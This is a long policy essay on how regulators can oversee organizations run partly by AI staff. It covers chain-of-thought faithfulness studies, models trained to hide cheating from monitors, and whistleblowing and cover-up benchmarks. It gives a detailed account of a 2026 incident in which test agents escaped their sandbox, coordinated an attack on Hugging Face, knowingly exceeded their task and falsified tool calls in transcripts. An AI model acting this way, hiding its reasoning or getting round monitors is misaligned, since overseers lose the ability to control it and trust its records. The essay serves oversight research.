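Investigators already want to read models' chains of thought, also called reasoning traces. In a follow-up letter about security incidents during tests of Anthropic's models, US Rep. Casar's office complained that the company had not fully answered a question about the prompts the models received and what their reasoning traces show. These traces would be most useful to overseers if they stated the real causes of what a model did, which researchers call faithfulness.

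In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether a model's chain of thought mentions a hint that influenced its answer. They asked models the same multiple-choice questions with and without a hint about the answer. The hint might be a user's stated opinion, or a message that the model had gained unauthorized access to the correct answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had probably caused the switch, so the researchers checked whether the chain of thought mentioned the hint. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%.

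The researchers also trained a model in settings that rewarded it for following a hint to a wrong answer. The model learned to exploit the hint in more than 99% of cases. In five of the six settings, it mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

Given these figures, a transcript that doesn't mention an influence would be only weak evidence that the influence was absent. Suppose that before reading session 42's reasoning, the regulator thinks there is a 50% chance that the demand for a rate below 5% caused the edit. If the model mentions a real influence 25% of the time and never invents one, reasoning that doesn't mention the demand lowers that probability only to 43% (0.375 ÷ 0.875). A mention would be much stronger evidence that the demand was the cause. The 25% comes from quiz questions put to a model of early 2025, so it shows how weak such evidence can be but isn't an estimate for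 current AI staff.

Quiz questions may also make reasoning look worse than it is, because a model can use a hint without having to work anything out in text. *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (Emmons, Jenner and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) reports that when a task was hard enough that models needed written reasoning to complete it, they had trouble hiding their aims from a monitor unless they received substantial help. An elaborate fraud that takes hours of planning should therefore leave more traces in the reasoning than a simple one, such as changing one number in a table, which takes almost no planning.

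Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI got a more encouraging result in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), which studied a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks, for instance by making tests pass without solving the problem. A second model that read the first model's chain of thought caught 95% of the cheating, compared with 60% for one that saw only its actions. But the researchers then penalized the first model during training whenever its reasoning revealed an intention to cheat. After enough of this training, it still cheated often but no longer wrote about its intention.

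A developer could cause the same harm by accident if the process that scores a model's work in training also has access to its reasoning. According to thezvi, Anthropic disclosed in its August 2026 risk report that it had exposed its models' reasoning to this kind of grading pressure "quite a lot". An overseer who reads a transcript therefore also needs to know how the developer trained the model, because clear reasoning deserves less trust if the model faced such pressure.

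Anthropic nevertheless argues in that report that its current models are unlikely to be good at acting covertly. In its tests, the models were poor at reasoning without writing it down, at leaving things out of their chain of thought and at disguising their actions. thezvi thinks the conclusion is probably right for now but distrusts the evidence, because a model that could hide its abilities might recognize a test and hide them there. Reasoning may also become less useful for monitoring as models advance. In September 2026 OpenAI said that the reasoning of its GPT-6 Astra model was less monitorable, meaning it gave a monitor less help in spotting misconduct.

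### Checking actions against other systems

A regulator can check what the AI did against other records, without trusting the AI's reasoning. If the transcript shows an edit at 9:07, the file store should have a new version of the table from that minute and, if it keeps old versions, the one with 8%. The machines that ran the tests should have a record of 80 failures. The regulator has its own copy of the table the company submitted. To go undetected, a false entry in the transcript would have to agree with all of these.

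The comparison is most convincing when someone else runs the other system. Banks record payments, for example, and email providers record messages. Bengio and colleagues describe how OpenAI's ChatGPT agent signs every request it sends to a website, so the site can verify that the request came from the agent. But each outside party sees only its own part of the work. Chan and colleagues note that an agent's operator can generally see all its outputs, while a tool's provider sees only what passes through that tool.

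These checks are worth doing even when a log has a valid signature. Kainan and Hershman explain that a signature shows who produced a record and that nobody has changed it since. The record may still have been incomplete or false from the start. They also cite an independent review of the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, which found falsified tool calls in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. An overseer should therefore treat a tool call in a transcript as a claim until another system confirms it.

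Confirming an action doesn't establish its purpose. Leaving out 40 tests is fraud if the aim was to get under the limit, but sound practice if a broken machine produced those results. In the OpenAI experiment, the monitor that saw only actions missed 40% of the cheating. The chief executive's guilt depends on the instruction at 9:03, which is where outside systems help least. A file store's records can confirm an edit and a bank's can confirm a payment, but when an executive gives an order to the company's own model on its own computers, the only copy may be in the company's log.

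## Finding misconduct in records too large for people to read

An order recorded in the company's log may still go unnoticed, because a large organization with AI staff produces far more text than investigators can read. Software has to do most of the reading and pass a small part of the text to people. How much this helps depends on how often the software is wrong and how rare misconduct is.

A regulator might have an AI system read one million transcripts, 10 of which show misconduct. If the system flags 99% of the transcripts that show misconduct and 1% of the rest, it will probably flag all 10, but it will also flag about 10,000 that show none. Only about one flag in a thousand would be correct. An investigator who spent 15 minutes on each flag would need about 2,500 hours, which is more than a year of full-time work.

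The difficulty is that misconduct is rare, appearing here in one of every 100,000 transcripts. Catching 100% of misconduct instead of 99% would hardly help. For half of the flags to be right, the system would have to wrongly flag only about one innocent transcript in 100,000, instead of one in 100.

The regulator can do better by having a second system review the flags or by asking a narrower question. The narrower question covers only the 2,000 transcripts in which AI staff handled safety results, and four of these show misconduct. In the table, every reader has the same 99% and 1% rates.

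| Search | True flags | False flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reader, all transcripts | 10 | 10,000 | 0.1% |
| A second reader checks the flags and makes unrelated errors | 10 | 100 | 9% |
| A second reader checks the flags and makes the same errors | 10 | 10,000 | 0.1% |
| One reader, narrower question | 4 | 20 | 17% |

It is hard to ensure that two AI readers make unrelated errors. If a company's security team writes pretend frauds to test its software, for example, both readers may well mistake them for real ones. The narrower question leaves only a day's work for one investigator, but it misses six of the ten cases, and the regulator has to know what to ask about. The regulator can learn that from an employee's tip, such as one from the engineer on the testing team.

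The 99% catch rate is probably also too high when the wrongdoers are leaders, because a chief executive who knows that software reads every order can word an improper one to look like routine business.

### What lawyers found, and what they thought they had found

A search can also miss most of the relevant documents without the searchers noticing. *An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System* (Blair and Maron, 1985) measured this in the defense of a large corporate lawsuit. The defense team used IBM's STAIRS software to search just under 40,000 documents, or roughly 350,000 pages, by keyword. Two lawyers wrote 51 requests for information. Two paralegals turned these into searches and revised them until the lawyer who had made the request was satisfied that the search had found more than 75% of the relevant documents.

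Blair and Maron then estimated the true share for 40 of the requests. They drew random samples from parts of the file where they expected the searches to have missed relevant documents. The lawyers judged these documents without knowing that they were samples. On average, the searches had found 20% of the relevant documents, with results ranging from 2.8% to 78.7% across requests. These are upper estimates, because the researchers didn't count relevant documents outside the parts of the file they sampled.

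The lawyers had little reason to suspect a problem, because about 79% of what the searches returned was relevant and they never saw the documents the searches had missed. They also knew the case well and were searching on behalf of their own side, which had a strong incentive to help them. An outside overseer would often have neither advantage.

The searches failed mainly because people describe the same thing in different words. The lawyers wanted everything about an accident, so the paralegals searched for "accident" along with the relevant names. Critics of the event called it an accident, but people who had been involved, and were perhaps to blame, tended to write about an "unfortunate situation" or a "difficulty". The minutes of one meeting opened with the remark that everyone knew why they were there. Keyword searches were therefore worst at finding documents written by the people with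 the most to hide.

When searchers added more words, they had fewer documents to read but missed more of the relevant ones. Blair and Maron illustrated this with a search that requires five words to appear together. If there is a 70% chance that the searcher thinks of each word and a 70% chance that a relevant document contains it, the search finds less than 3% of the relevant documents (0.7¹⁰ is about 0.028). They also argued that searches get worse as collections grow. Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts in its own records, about 12,000 times the number of documents in this lawsuit.

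The study is old, and it tested keyword software, which cannot recognize that "unfortunate situation" refers to an accident. In *Blair and Maron Still Must Die*, a blog post for a company that sells document-review software, Simon argues that the legal industry should stop giving the study so much weight. He quotes the Sedona Conference, a legal research body, which credits later research with methods that handle ambiguous language better and so make searches more complete and accurate. Language models should improve on those methods because they can respond to the meaning of a passage as well as its words.

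Lawyers who buy such tools may still get no figures on how well they work. In November 2026, Amazon Web Services announced legal features for Quick, its AI workspace, and told reporters that these could help review documents and assess privilege, which is whether a party may withhold a document as a protected legal communication. Robinson's *AWS Quick legal launch pitches privilege assessment without accuracy figures* (2026) reports that neither Amazon nor Epiq, a document-review company that connected its products to Quick, gave an accuracy or error rate for this work. Amazon left the final decision on privilege to lawyers, and its user guide advised against relying on preview features for critical work. Robinson's publication has an interest in the matter because its founder is also an executive at one of Epiq's competitors, but anyone can check the announcements for such figures.

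An overseer would need to measure for itself how much misconduct the reader catches, and random checks of unflagged transcripts are impractical when misconduct is very rare. Suppose the reader missed five of the 10 guilty transcripts. Investigators would have to read about 45% of the unflagged transcripts to have a 95% chance of finding even one of the five (1 − 0.55⁵ is about 0.95). It would take less work to insert invented cases of misconduct among the real transcripts and count how many the reader flags. This works only to the extent that the invented cases resemble real ones, including those in which a careful executive writes nothing incriminating.

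### Who supplies the AI that reads

A regulator without an AI system of its own might accept one from the company it is investigating. In Route Fifty's *AI auditing AI*, Alan Shark, who teaches public policy at George Mason University, asks who would audit an AI auditor and warns that two models trained on similar data may share the same blind spots. He favors independent auditors, as in finance, because a company that audited itself could have a conflict of interest.

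The danger is greatest when the same company built both the AI staff and the reader. If their training had taught the AI staff to treat a convenient "revised method" as sound practice, a reader with the same training might see nothing wrong with the edit to the safety results, even though no one had set out to deceive the regulator. A company that did want to deceive the regulator could train the reader to ignore anything done under the chief executive's account, an example of the hidden loyalties Tom Davidson worries about.

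Ordinary accuracy tests might not expose such a loyalty. If the leadership committed one in ten cases of misconduct, a reader that caught 99% of the cases by ordinary staff and none by the leadership would still catch 89% overall. To detect the gap, the regulator would have to insert test transcripts in which leaders appear to give improper orders, and the company would have to be unable to tell them from real ones.

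Using another developer's model is safer, but if the organization under review is far ahead in AI, every other model may be much less capable than its AI staff. A weaker model could still notice simple signs of misconduct, such as a failure rate that changed from 8% to 4.2% shortly before a deadline, though it might miss a subtle flaw in a statistical method. The regulator could also run both models and start with the transcripts that only the outside one flagged. Many of these would be false alarms, but they would also include any misconduct it caught that the company's model had learned to overlook.

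The overseer should choose the questions, keep the test cases secret and have people examine the most serious flags, no matter who supplies the AI that reads the records. Outside groups already use AI for this kind of work. METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofits that study AI risks, used it on the records of the Hugging Face incident.

### Sending flags to an outside body

A whistleblower can alert a regulator without being asked, but even an excellent tool for reading records doesn't help a regulator that has no reason to request them. To address this, either software can warn an outside body when it finds signs of misconduct, or the AI staff can report misconduct themselves.

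Forethought proposes that the United States government log its use of AI comprehensively and have suspicious AI behavior automatically flagged to oversight bodies, ideally congressional committees or something like the FISA courts, which review requests for intelligence surveillance. There is a partial precedent in finance, where institutions already use systems that identify suspicious activity and alert regulators (Jeong, Pham and colleagues, *AI Snitches Get Glitches*, 2026).

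Such warnings are less useful because misconduct is rare. At the rates used above, a company whose AI staff produced a million transcripts a day would send its overseer 10,000 false warnings daily. The overseer would soon stop reading them, and the company could later say truthfully that it had reported the fraud. It makes more sense to flag a few well-defined acts that are seldom innocent, such as changing a safety result after the tests have finished, though such a list would miss any misconduct its drafters hadn't foreseen.

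*Whistleblowing and the machine* (Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues, 2026) proposes that machines normally report misconduct first to a company's own compliance staff, then to an independent auditor, and then to a regulator. A report can skip compliance when the matter is urgent, and it can move to the next step if compliance fails to deal with it. This is sensible for most misconduct, since the company can correct a clerk's false invoice faster than a regulator could.

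When the chief executive is the suspect, the compliance office may be the worst place to start. Its head may work for the executive, who would then have time to prepare an explanation or pressure witnesses. In the invented case, the executive wanted the new table by noon, so a report held for an internal inquiry would reach the regulator after the false figure did. The ladder would work better if reports about senior leaders went straight to the outside body and the company had no say in what counted as urgent.

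### Tests of AI systems that report misconduct

Some AI agents try to report misconduct without being asked. Jeong and colleagues describe two benchmarks that measure this. SnitchBench uses four scenarios and counts how often an agent that finds evidence of great harm contacts the government or the media. WhistleBench uses five and varies conditions such as the complexity of the agent's task and the tools available to it. With so few scenarios, neither can show how agents behave across the range of ordinary office work.

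The researchers built a larger test, SurveilBench, with 330 invented scenarios set in companies, schools and police forces. In each one, the agent receives 11 files. Five contain evidence of a problem, five are routine papers, and the last is a contact list that may include compliance staff, a government agency and a journalist. In one scenario, a company's home batteries have caught fire and burned people. According to an internal memo, the company must report the hazard, but a manager asks an AI assistant to soften the language and avoid the word "recall". The user might ask the agent only for a summary of the files, and the researchers check whether it also sends the evidence to someone else.

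Six of the ten models tested made an agent report its user without any instruction to do so. According to the paper's abstract, several models did this in at least 3% to 30% of cases. The scenarios also cover private matters that an agent shouldn't report, such as an employee's job search, so silence was sometimes correct and the rates don't show how often these models would report a serious crime.

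When the researchers rewrote the agent's standing instructions to encourage reporting, almost all the models reported in more than 75% of cases. For some, a few rounds of editing raised the rate from under 10%. Whoever writes the standing instructions therefore has great influence over how much an agent reports. A company could presumably use that influence to prevent reports about its leaders while encouraging reports about everyone else.

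Jeong and colleagues demonstrated how easily the second use could arise. Using Anthropic's Claude Cowork, they gave an agent hidden instructions to send a student's supervisor a summary of the student's tasks, including anything relevant to "career growth opportunities". The agent found a job offer from another employer and told the supervisor about it. A company could use similar instructions to find an employee preparing to go to a regulator.

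The models also sometimes acted against the organization. When Gemini 3.1 Pro inferred from its instructions that an employer was spying on its staff, it treated the spying as the misconduct, and in several cases it emailed outside regulators. An overseer might welcome such reports, but an agent with only its instructions and a few files can't easily tell unlawful spying from monitoring that staff have agreed to.

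Other tests are less encouraging. *I must delete the evidence* (2026) tested 16 models by prompting them to suppress evidence of fraud and violent crime for a company's benefit. Most helped, and very often wrote explicitly in their reasoning that they were covering up a crime. Four models, from Anthropic and OpenAI, consistently behaved well. But the researchers based their scenario on an earlier Anthropic experiment, so these four may have been trained on similar examples or recognized that they were being tested.

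Raconteur's *AI agents 'consistently' violate EU law* describes a related study by the Aithos Research Foundation, a Dutch nonprofit.

Raconteur reports that Aithos put agents in simulated workplaces and gave them tasks they could complete only by breaking European privacy or AI law. The best performer, Claude Opus 4.7, stayed within the law in 54% of cases, GPT 5.5 in 38% and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 10%. Many agents noted an ethical concern about their task, but most went ahead anyway.

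These two studies tested whether agents would refuse or obey, not whether they would report misconduct, but they suggest a practical use for records. An agent that recognizes a crime and helps with it anyway may leave a written admission in its transcript. Software that searched for such admissions could alert an overseer even if the agent reported no one. This would work only if the agent recorded its reasoning honestly and could not delete the transcript along with the other evidence.

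In September 2026, two hotlines opened for AI agents to report suspected misbehavior by other agents, according to Euronews' *Got a rogue AI?* (2026). Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research built one of them, the AI Contact Hotline. It can receive messages even from agents with very limited network access, according to Multiplayer.it's *Ora gli agenti IA possono segnalarsi tra loro e denunciare comportamenti pericolosi*. A company that controls its own network could presumably block both hotlines.

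### Whether AI staff should report their own leaders

Slavkovik and colleagues argue that AI agents should be able to blow the whistle, because secrecy rules sometimes protect wrongdoing and no designer can foresee every case in which an agent should break them. The argument is stronger when AI staff replace people. An agent that receives the chief executive's order may be the only witness to it, and it could alert the regulator within hours without risking a salary or career.

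A low rate of reporting could still help expose a fraud that took many sessions. If an agent reported misconduct in 3% of sessions and each session were independent, a fraud that needed two sessions would have a 6% chance of exposure, and one that needed 100 would have a 95% chance. But sessions that run the same model are hardly independent. An average of 3% could mean that the model nearly always reports a few kinds of misconduct and never reports the rest, in which case a hundred sessions would be little more likely to expose a fraud than one. Among a hundred human employees, at least a few might judge the matter differently and report it.

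False accusations are the most obvious drawback. Suppose a company's AI staff run a million sessions a year, 10 of which involve serious misconduct. If they reported 30% of the real cases and wrongly reported one innocent session in a thousand, the regulator would receive three true reports and about 1,000 false ones. Each false report could harm someone's reputation. An agent that saw 40 failed tests disappear from a table might report fraud even if there was a sound reason to exclude them.

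People could also manipulate the reports. An agent judges a situation largely from the files it reads, so a rival or an angry employee could plant a forged memo that makes an innocent manager look guilty. A guilty executive could plant a forged approval that makes a fraud look legitimate. Slavkovik and colleagues propose that an institution screen each report before it receives protection, checking among other things that reliable evidence does not contradict it. Such screening would catch a forged memo only if investigators had other records that the forger could not reach.

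They also identify reasons why companies would resist. A reporting channel costs money, takes away a company's advantage of knowing more than outsiders, and might be exploited by attackers to extract confidential information. It is also legally unclear whether the European Union's whistleblowing directive protects an engineer who builds a system that does the reporting, or who would be liable if that system made a false accusation.

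A company that trains its own AI staff has a simpler way to resist. Slavkovik and colleagues point out that an agent's producer can monitor and modify both its behavior and its internal workings, which no employer can do to an employee. Developers openly use this power for legitimate ends. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out the values and behavior that Anthropic intends its Claude models to have, and states that its content "directly shapes Claude's behavior". A developer could use the same kind of training to make its AI staff take every concern to management and never to a regulator. The change would apply to every copy of the model at once.

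Publishing such a policy would let outsiders object to it, but they would still have to check that the company's internal models followed it. A regulator could give these models staged orders to commit fraud and count how many they reported. A company that expected the test could train its models to report frauds that resembled the staged ones and stay silent about the rest.

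## What outsiders learned from the Hugging Face incident records

In the summer of 2026, three researchers got a chance to see how outsiders cope with the records of a real incident, which benchmarks and staged orders can't show. AI agents at OpenAI had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a cybersecurity test in which each agent must exploit a particular flaw in a program to capture a hidden code called a flag. It had unintentionally given many of the agents tasks with no solution. OpenAI wanted the agents to work alone and offline, but from July 8, agents used an internal server for software packages to reach the internet and leave one another messages. Between July 11 and July 13, they took control of parts of Hugging Face's systems while looking for ways to pass the test. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16.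 OpenAI found evidence on July 20 that its own agents were responsible and said so publicly the next day.

The incident shows how well outsiders can work out what a large group of AI agents did, and why, from records a company chose to share. Nobody at OpenAI told the agents to attack anyone, so the incident can't show whether records would expose a leader who gives an improper order.

### The terms of the investigation

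Under pressure to explain itself, OpenAI promised on July 24 to publish a technical report after a review with outside advisors, overseen by its Safety and Security Committee, according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026). On July 29 it also agreed to an independent investigation by Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of Redwood Research.

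In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) answer seven questions they had agreed on with OpenAI: which models took part, what instructions the models had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they concealed anything, whether they worked together, and whether the test itself contributed to their behavior. OpenAI requested the last question.

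The agreed window ran from June 26 to July 13, though nearly all the transcripts dated from July 7 or later. The window excluded the agents' first unauthorized messages in May and their takeover of parts of OpenAI's own systems after July 13. The investigators also agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards, its handling of the incident or its plans to prevent another.

The outsiders worked at OpenAI for six days over three visits and could study the logs only while they were there, according to The Indian Express. They could ask for data but could not retrieve it from OpenAI's systems. They took no payment, but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their public report. It allowed them to quote 30 excerpts of the agents' reasoning word for word, although their private report to the company had contained more than 100.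 According to a statement at the front of the public report, OpenAI removed nothing else that was important to the conclusions, except where noted.

In July, METR had proposed much wider access. The table compares what the investigators received with METR's proposal, as described in The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

| Access METR proposed | Access the investigators had |
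|---|---|
| Run every model involved and try to reproduce its behavior | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the internal research model behind about 95% of the agents |
| Complete transcripts, or the environments in which the agents worked | About 1,300 transcripts, which covered nearly all the agents on the main message board from July 7 to July 13 |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
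| Searches of the training data for similar incidents | None, because the agreement did not cover training |

OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the internal model and that its own researchers could not use it either. This was a sensible precaution, but it prevented investigators from rerunning the agents. They could not, for example, test whether an agent would still have joined the attack without its peers' messages.

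### How the investigators found out what was missing

On their first visit, the investigators began with about 80 transcripts and a partial copy of the message board. OpenAI gave them about 200 more transcripts when they asked for a broader set, and gave them the full board late on the last day. The board had about 1.2 million entries, but most were fragments of files, and the investigators counted just over 70,000 separate messages and files.

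OpenAI had selected the transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion. To see how much this search had missed, the investigators drew 100 random messages from the board and looked for the transcripts of the agents that wrote them. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the investigators found the matching transcripts for only three of those. OpenAI repeated the test on a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts covered about 30% of the relevant activity.

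OpenAI then collected about 1,200 transcripts with a simpler search for any agent that had used the board. When the investigators repeated their test on the new set, they traced 93 of 100 messages to the exact action that produced them and another six to a likely author.

Overseers could use this kind of test elsewhere, because it needs only two systems that recorded the same events. If a message exists but its author's transcript is missing, someone has left the transcript out, by accident or on purpose. The test can't reveal work that neither system recorded.

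The additional data changed the findings. Cotra told The Indian Express that the team's view of the incident "changed in big ways" over the six days. The investigators did not learn until the third visit that agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts. An earlier AI search for deception had missed this. If the investigation had ended after the two days OpenAI first offered, the public might never have learned of the falsification.

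### What the records revealed

About 1,200 agents used the message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. An agent that had concluded its task was impossible posted the first message, asking for ideas. Ten hours later, an agent with the same task and a much larger computing budget found the board. The first agent sent it a file of notes and let it take over.

The second agent became a kind of manager. While it was active, it sent roughly a tenth of all the assignments on the board, and agents that accepted them often passed parts on to others. The investigators picked 30 agents at random and could trace work that nine of them had received back to the second agent. The agents' messages therefore helped somewhat with Bovens's problem of many hands, even though the agents had never belonged to an official hierarchy.

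The agents also developed their own rules for working together. They claimed ownership of projects, told others to hold off, and vetoed plans. When one agent accidentally impersonated another, some began to sign their messages cryptographically. Others persuaded agents with little computing budget left to try risky experiments that could end their own runs but would give the group useful information.

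The reasoning in the transcripts gave the investigators evidence of motive that they could hardly have obtained from a human witness. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. They kept going and attacked Hugging Face because they mistakenly believed that a grader would read their transcripts and fail them for obtaining the flag in the wrong way. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so they could have submitted their flags and passed. Someone who saw only the intrusion might have assumed that the agents wanted the answers to the test.

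To study motives, the investigators used AI to examine 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It found that 97 wanted access to the grader or information about it, and 89 wanted solutions or records of other attempts. About a quarter had received a direct assignment, and about a fifth wanted to help their peers. An agent could have several motives, and the investigators did not have time to check the classifications in detail. They concluded that learning about the grader had mattered more than finding answers. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) puts more weight on the search for solutions, calling it "a primary driver" of the incident. Readers could disagree about why the agents had acted even with the agents' reasoning in writing.

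There was less doubt that the agents knew they were exceeding their instructions. Many wrote that an attack on Hugging Face was outside the scope of their task. One justified carrying on by writing, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." While the agents were discussing plans from a system they had already hacked, another vetoed a proposal to email a dataset's owner because this would be social engineering, which means manipulating a person to gain access.

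These admissions are useful only if the reasoning was honest. The investigators searched for agents that planned to disguise their reasoning and found none, although at least 20% of agents showed a clear interest in altering the record of their actions. The investigators suggest that the agents may have learned not to worry about graders reading their reasoning, because OpenAI tries to avoid training on it. If so, avoiding that training helped make the transcripts informative.

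### Warnings before the attack

OpenAI staff saw signs of trouble well before July. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the first message between agents came on May 12, when one left a note asking for a missing file. By May 26, agents had found a way onto the internet. Around that time, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and noticed some of the forbidden internet access.

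On June 27 a security tool raised an alert. The staff on call linked it to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using the package server as a message board, and advised that the run did not need to stop. On July 5, after heavy use by agents had crashed the server, staff found that someone or something had gained administrator access. They took the server offline, rebuilt it and fixed the weaknesses they knew about. ExploitGym runs resumed on July 7, and the agents had a new message board the next day.

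OpenAI said the leaders who handled the July 5 response did not understand that the agents had been communicating or why it mattered. Metz and Stone reported that the company conceded it could have responded sooner. Another alert, on July 19, led OpenAI to the agents, three days after Hugging Face had told the public about the intrusion.

Records existed throughout this period, and some employees had noticed the relevant activity, but the link between them and the people who could stop the tests failed. The public still doesn't know whom the team told in May, or why the staff on call let the run continue in June. The outside investigators could not answer these questions because OpenAI's handling of the incident was beyond their scope. The two reports contain more information about what individual agents were thinking on July 11 than about what the responsible managers knew on June 27.

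The rebuild also cleared the old message board, and the investigators saw no messages from June 26 to July 6 and only one transcript from before the board was cleared. OpenAI reports that it preserved the old server's storage. It assured the investigators that they were not missing any critical steps from that period, but the investigators had no way to check.

OpenAI already used software to monitor chains of thought in much of its other work, but not in these tests. It says that its current monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That claim deserves some caution, because OpenAI used lessons from this incident to improve its monitoring for the same kinds of behavior. OpenAI now requires such monitoring for all training and tests in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. For the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity if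 they can't show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

### Whether any agent warned a human

None of the agents appears to have warned a human. The investigators used AI to search all the agents' transcripts for any agent that tried to report the cheating or the attack, or considered it. The search found ten possible cases, of which three to six were real. In each of these, the agent considered telling a human but did not.

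Some of these agents reasoned that reporting wasn't part of their task. Others saw no obvious way to report and didn't look for one. One noted that it had no user to notify. A few took their concerns to the message board instead, as if the other agents were the proper authority.

Some agents refused to take part. OpenAI quotes two that called the activity unethical or said they should not join, and it says that a few took destructive action to stop the transfer of private data. But an agent that quietly refuses does not help an overseer who isn't reading its transcript. The large number of agents also didn't offer much protection, because nearly all were copies of one model and they could read one another's messages.

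These agents had no reporting channel, while agents in the SurveilBench tests received a list of contacts, so the result should not be read as a general rate of whistleblowing by AI. It does suggest that an overseer who wants reports from AI staff should give them an address for those reports and tell them when to use it.

### Gaps, false entries and unreliable readers

Even the final set of records had gaps. The investigators estimate it contained a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the main board between July 7 and July 13. Most transcripts were missing a small portion, often because an agent's virtual computer had reset and lost its recent history. Some agents had also exchanged files through outside services.

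It is more troubling that at least 96 transcripts, or about 7%, contained tool calls that did not match what the agent had done. The true share is probably somewhat higher, because the AI search missed some falsified entries that the investigators found in other ways. All the examples they found were small experiments and easy to recognize, and the agents seem to have been trying to fool the imagined grader rather than people. The investigators saw no sign that any agent had rewritten an earlier part of its transcript, but couldn't rule it out.

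Agents also had a chance to alter the message board, because they had gained administrator control of the systems that ran it by the time OpenAI copied it on July 20. The investigators thought the agents probably hadn't changed much, since the investigators had seen several agents try to delete or edit messages and none succeed. But the investigators had no transcripts from the days when the agents had the most control. A company that lets its AI staff access the only copy of a log can't be sure the log is intact, even if every person involved is honest.

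The records were also too long for three people to read. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the pieces of words that language models process. If the average was two million tokens, or about 1.5 million words, one person reading 250 words a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need about 65 years to read them all. The investigators therefore gave most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. They used free credits worth about $300 per transcript to analyze a little under a week of activity.

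These AI readers made mistakes that the investigators thought a careful person would mostly have avoided. One left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to accept the outlook of the agents they were studying. For example, one agent used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's code, with a description that made it look harmless, and the AI reader didn't make clear that this was deceptive. The investigators asked a second AI reader to review the case, and it replied that the first may have overstated the concern, because other agents on the board had approved the change. Wijk described the AI analysis to The Indian Express as "very credulous", and Greenblatt jokingly called the project a "slop-vestigation".

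GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models involved in the attack, accounting for about 5% of the agents. The investigators never caught it lying, but they said they might not have noticed if it had. They checked what they could by hand, and said they could not have done a similar investigation in the time available without AI. Their main findings about the attack rest on many messages and transcripts, so a few bad summaries would not overturn them. Their finding that few agents tried to deceive humans is less secure, because evidence of deception is what a credulous reader would be most likely to miss.

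### The dispute over the terms

In *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, Jackson and Ford (2026) credit OpenAI for inviting outsiders but object that the company "got to decide who the investigators were and what they saw". Buck Shlegeris, who runs Greenblatt's employer, Redwood Research, told The Indian Express that the investigation had covered only a small part of what happened. He thought the agents' takeover of OpenAI's own systems probably mattered more for judging how serious the incident was and whether the company was fixing the problem.

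Other critics compared the terms with those in older industries. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, a policy research nonprofit, said outsiders can get access to nuclear and aircraft systems even though their makers also care about intellectual property. A commenter on LessWrong's copy of the report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, wanted investigators to have editorial independence and the kind of access given to the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents.

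OpenAI called the collaboration an important precedent and said it would use the lessons to improve its support for future investigations. The investigators found the staff forthcoming, and noted that OpenAI had invited them back twice and given them more data when they pointed out gaps. OpenAI also let them publish their criticisms of the data and describe the limits of their access, which a company determined to hide the incident would hardly have allowed.

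Their report also shows a drawback of relying on companies to invite investigators. In a footnote, the investigators say they knew their work might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this influenced some of their drafting, editing and redaction decisions. They stand by their conclusions, but an investigator with a legal right of access would have less reason to worry about being invited back.

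Security and trade secrets can justify some of the restrictions, since a public report should not teach readers how to break into a server and competitors could learn from unedited reasoning. They explain less well why the agreement left out OpenAI's own response to the warnings, because an outsider could have examined that response at OpenAI's offices and kept the technical details confidential.

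The investigators could question staff and publish their judgement, but they could not impose consequences in Bovens's sense. OpenAI itself decided to pause some training, shut down the internal model and tighten its monitoring. Cotra argued afterwards that the public should not have to rely on companies to bring in investigators or share data voluntarily. Rep. Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia called for mandatory reporting of such incidents and asked to co-sponsor the AI Kill Switch Act. The bipartisan bill would create a framework for independent oversight and a way to shut down dangerous models.

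OpenAI also had less control over what became public than a dominant organization might have. Its agents had attacked another company, which disclosed the intrusion before OpenAI knew its agents were responsible. Other AI executives then demanded details. If the agents had stayed inside OpenAI's network, there would have been no victim to tell the public, and outsiders might not have known there were any records to ask for.

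## How an organization can keep its records selectively

When AI staff alter a safety result inside their own company's network, the company decides which records of the episode survive. It can mislead overseers without forging anything, by choosing which records to make, keep or disclose.

An organization can keep its records selectively at six points. The table shows how each one applies to the chief executive's order to get the failure rate in the regulator's table under 5%.

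| What the company does | What the regulator sees | Whether the gap is visible |
|---|---|---|
| Never makes the record, because the chief executive telephones a deputy | A bland typed request to recalculate a table | Seldom, unless a rule required someone to record the order |
| Sets transcripts to expire after 30 days | An empty archive and a written deletion policy | Yes, but honest companies with the same policy have the same gap |
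| Labels the transcript privileged or secret, because a lawyer took part in the session | An entry in a list of withheld documents, if the law requires a list | Usually, though the regulator can't read the contents |
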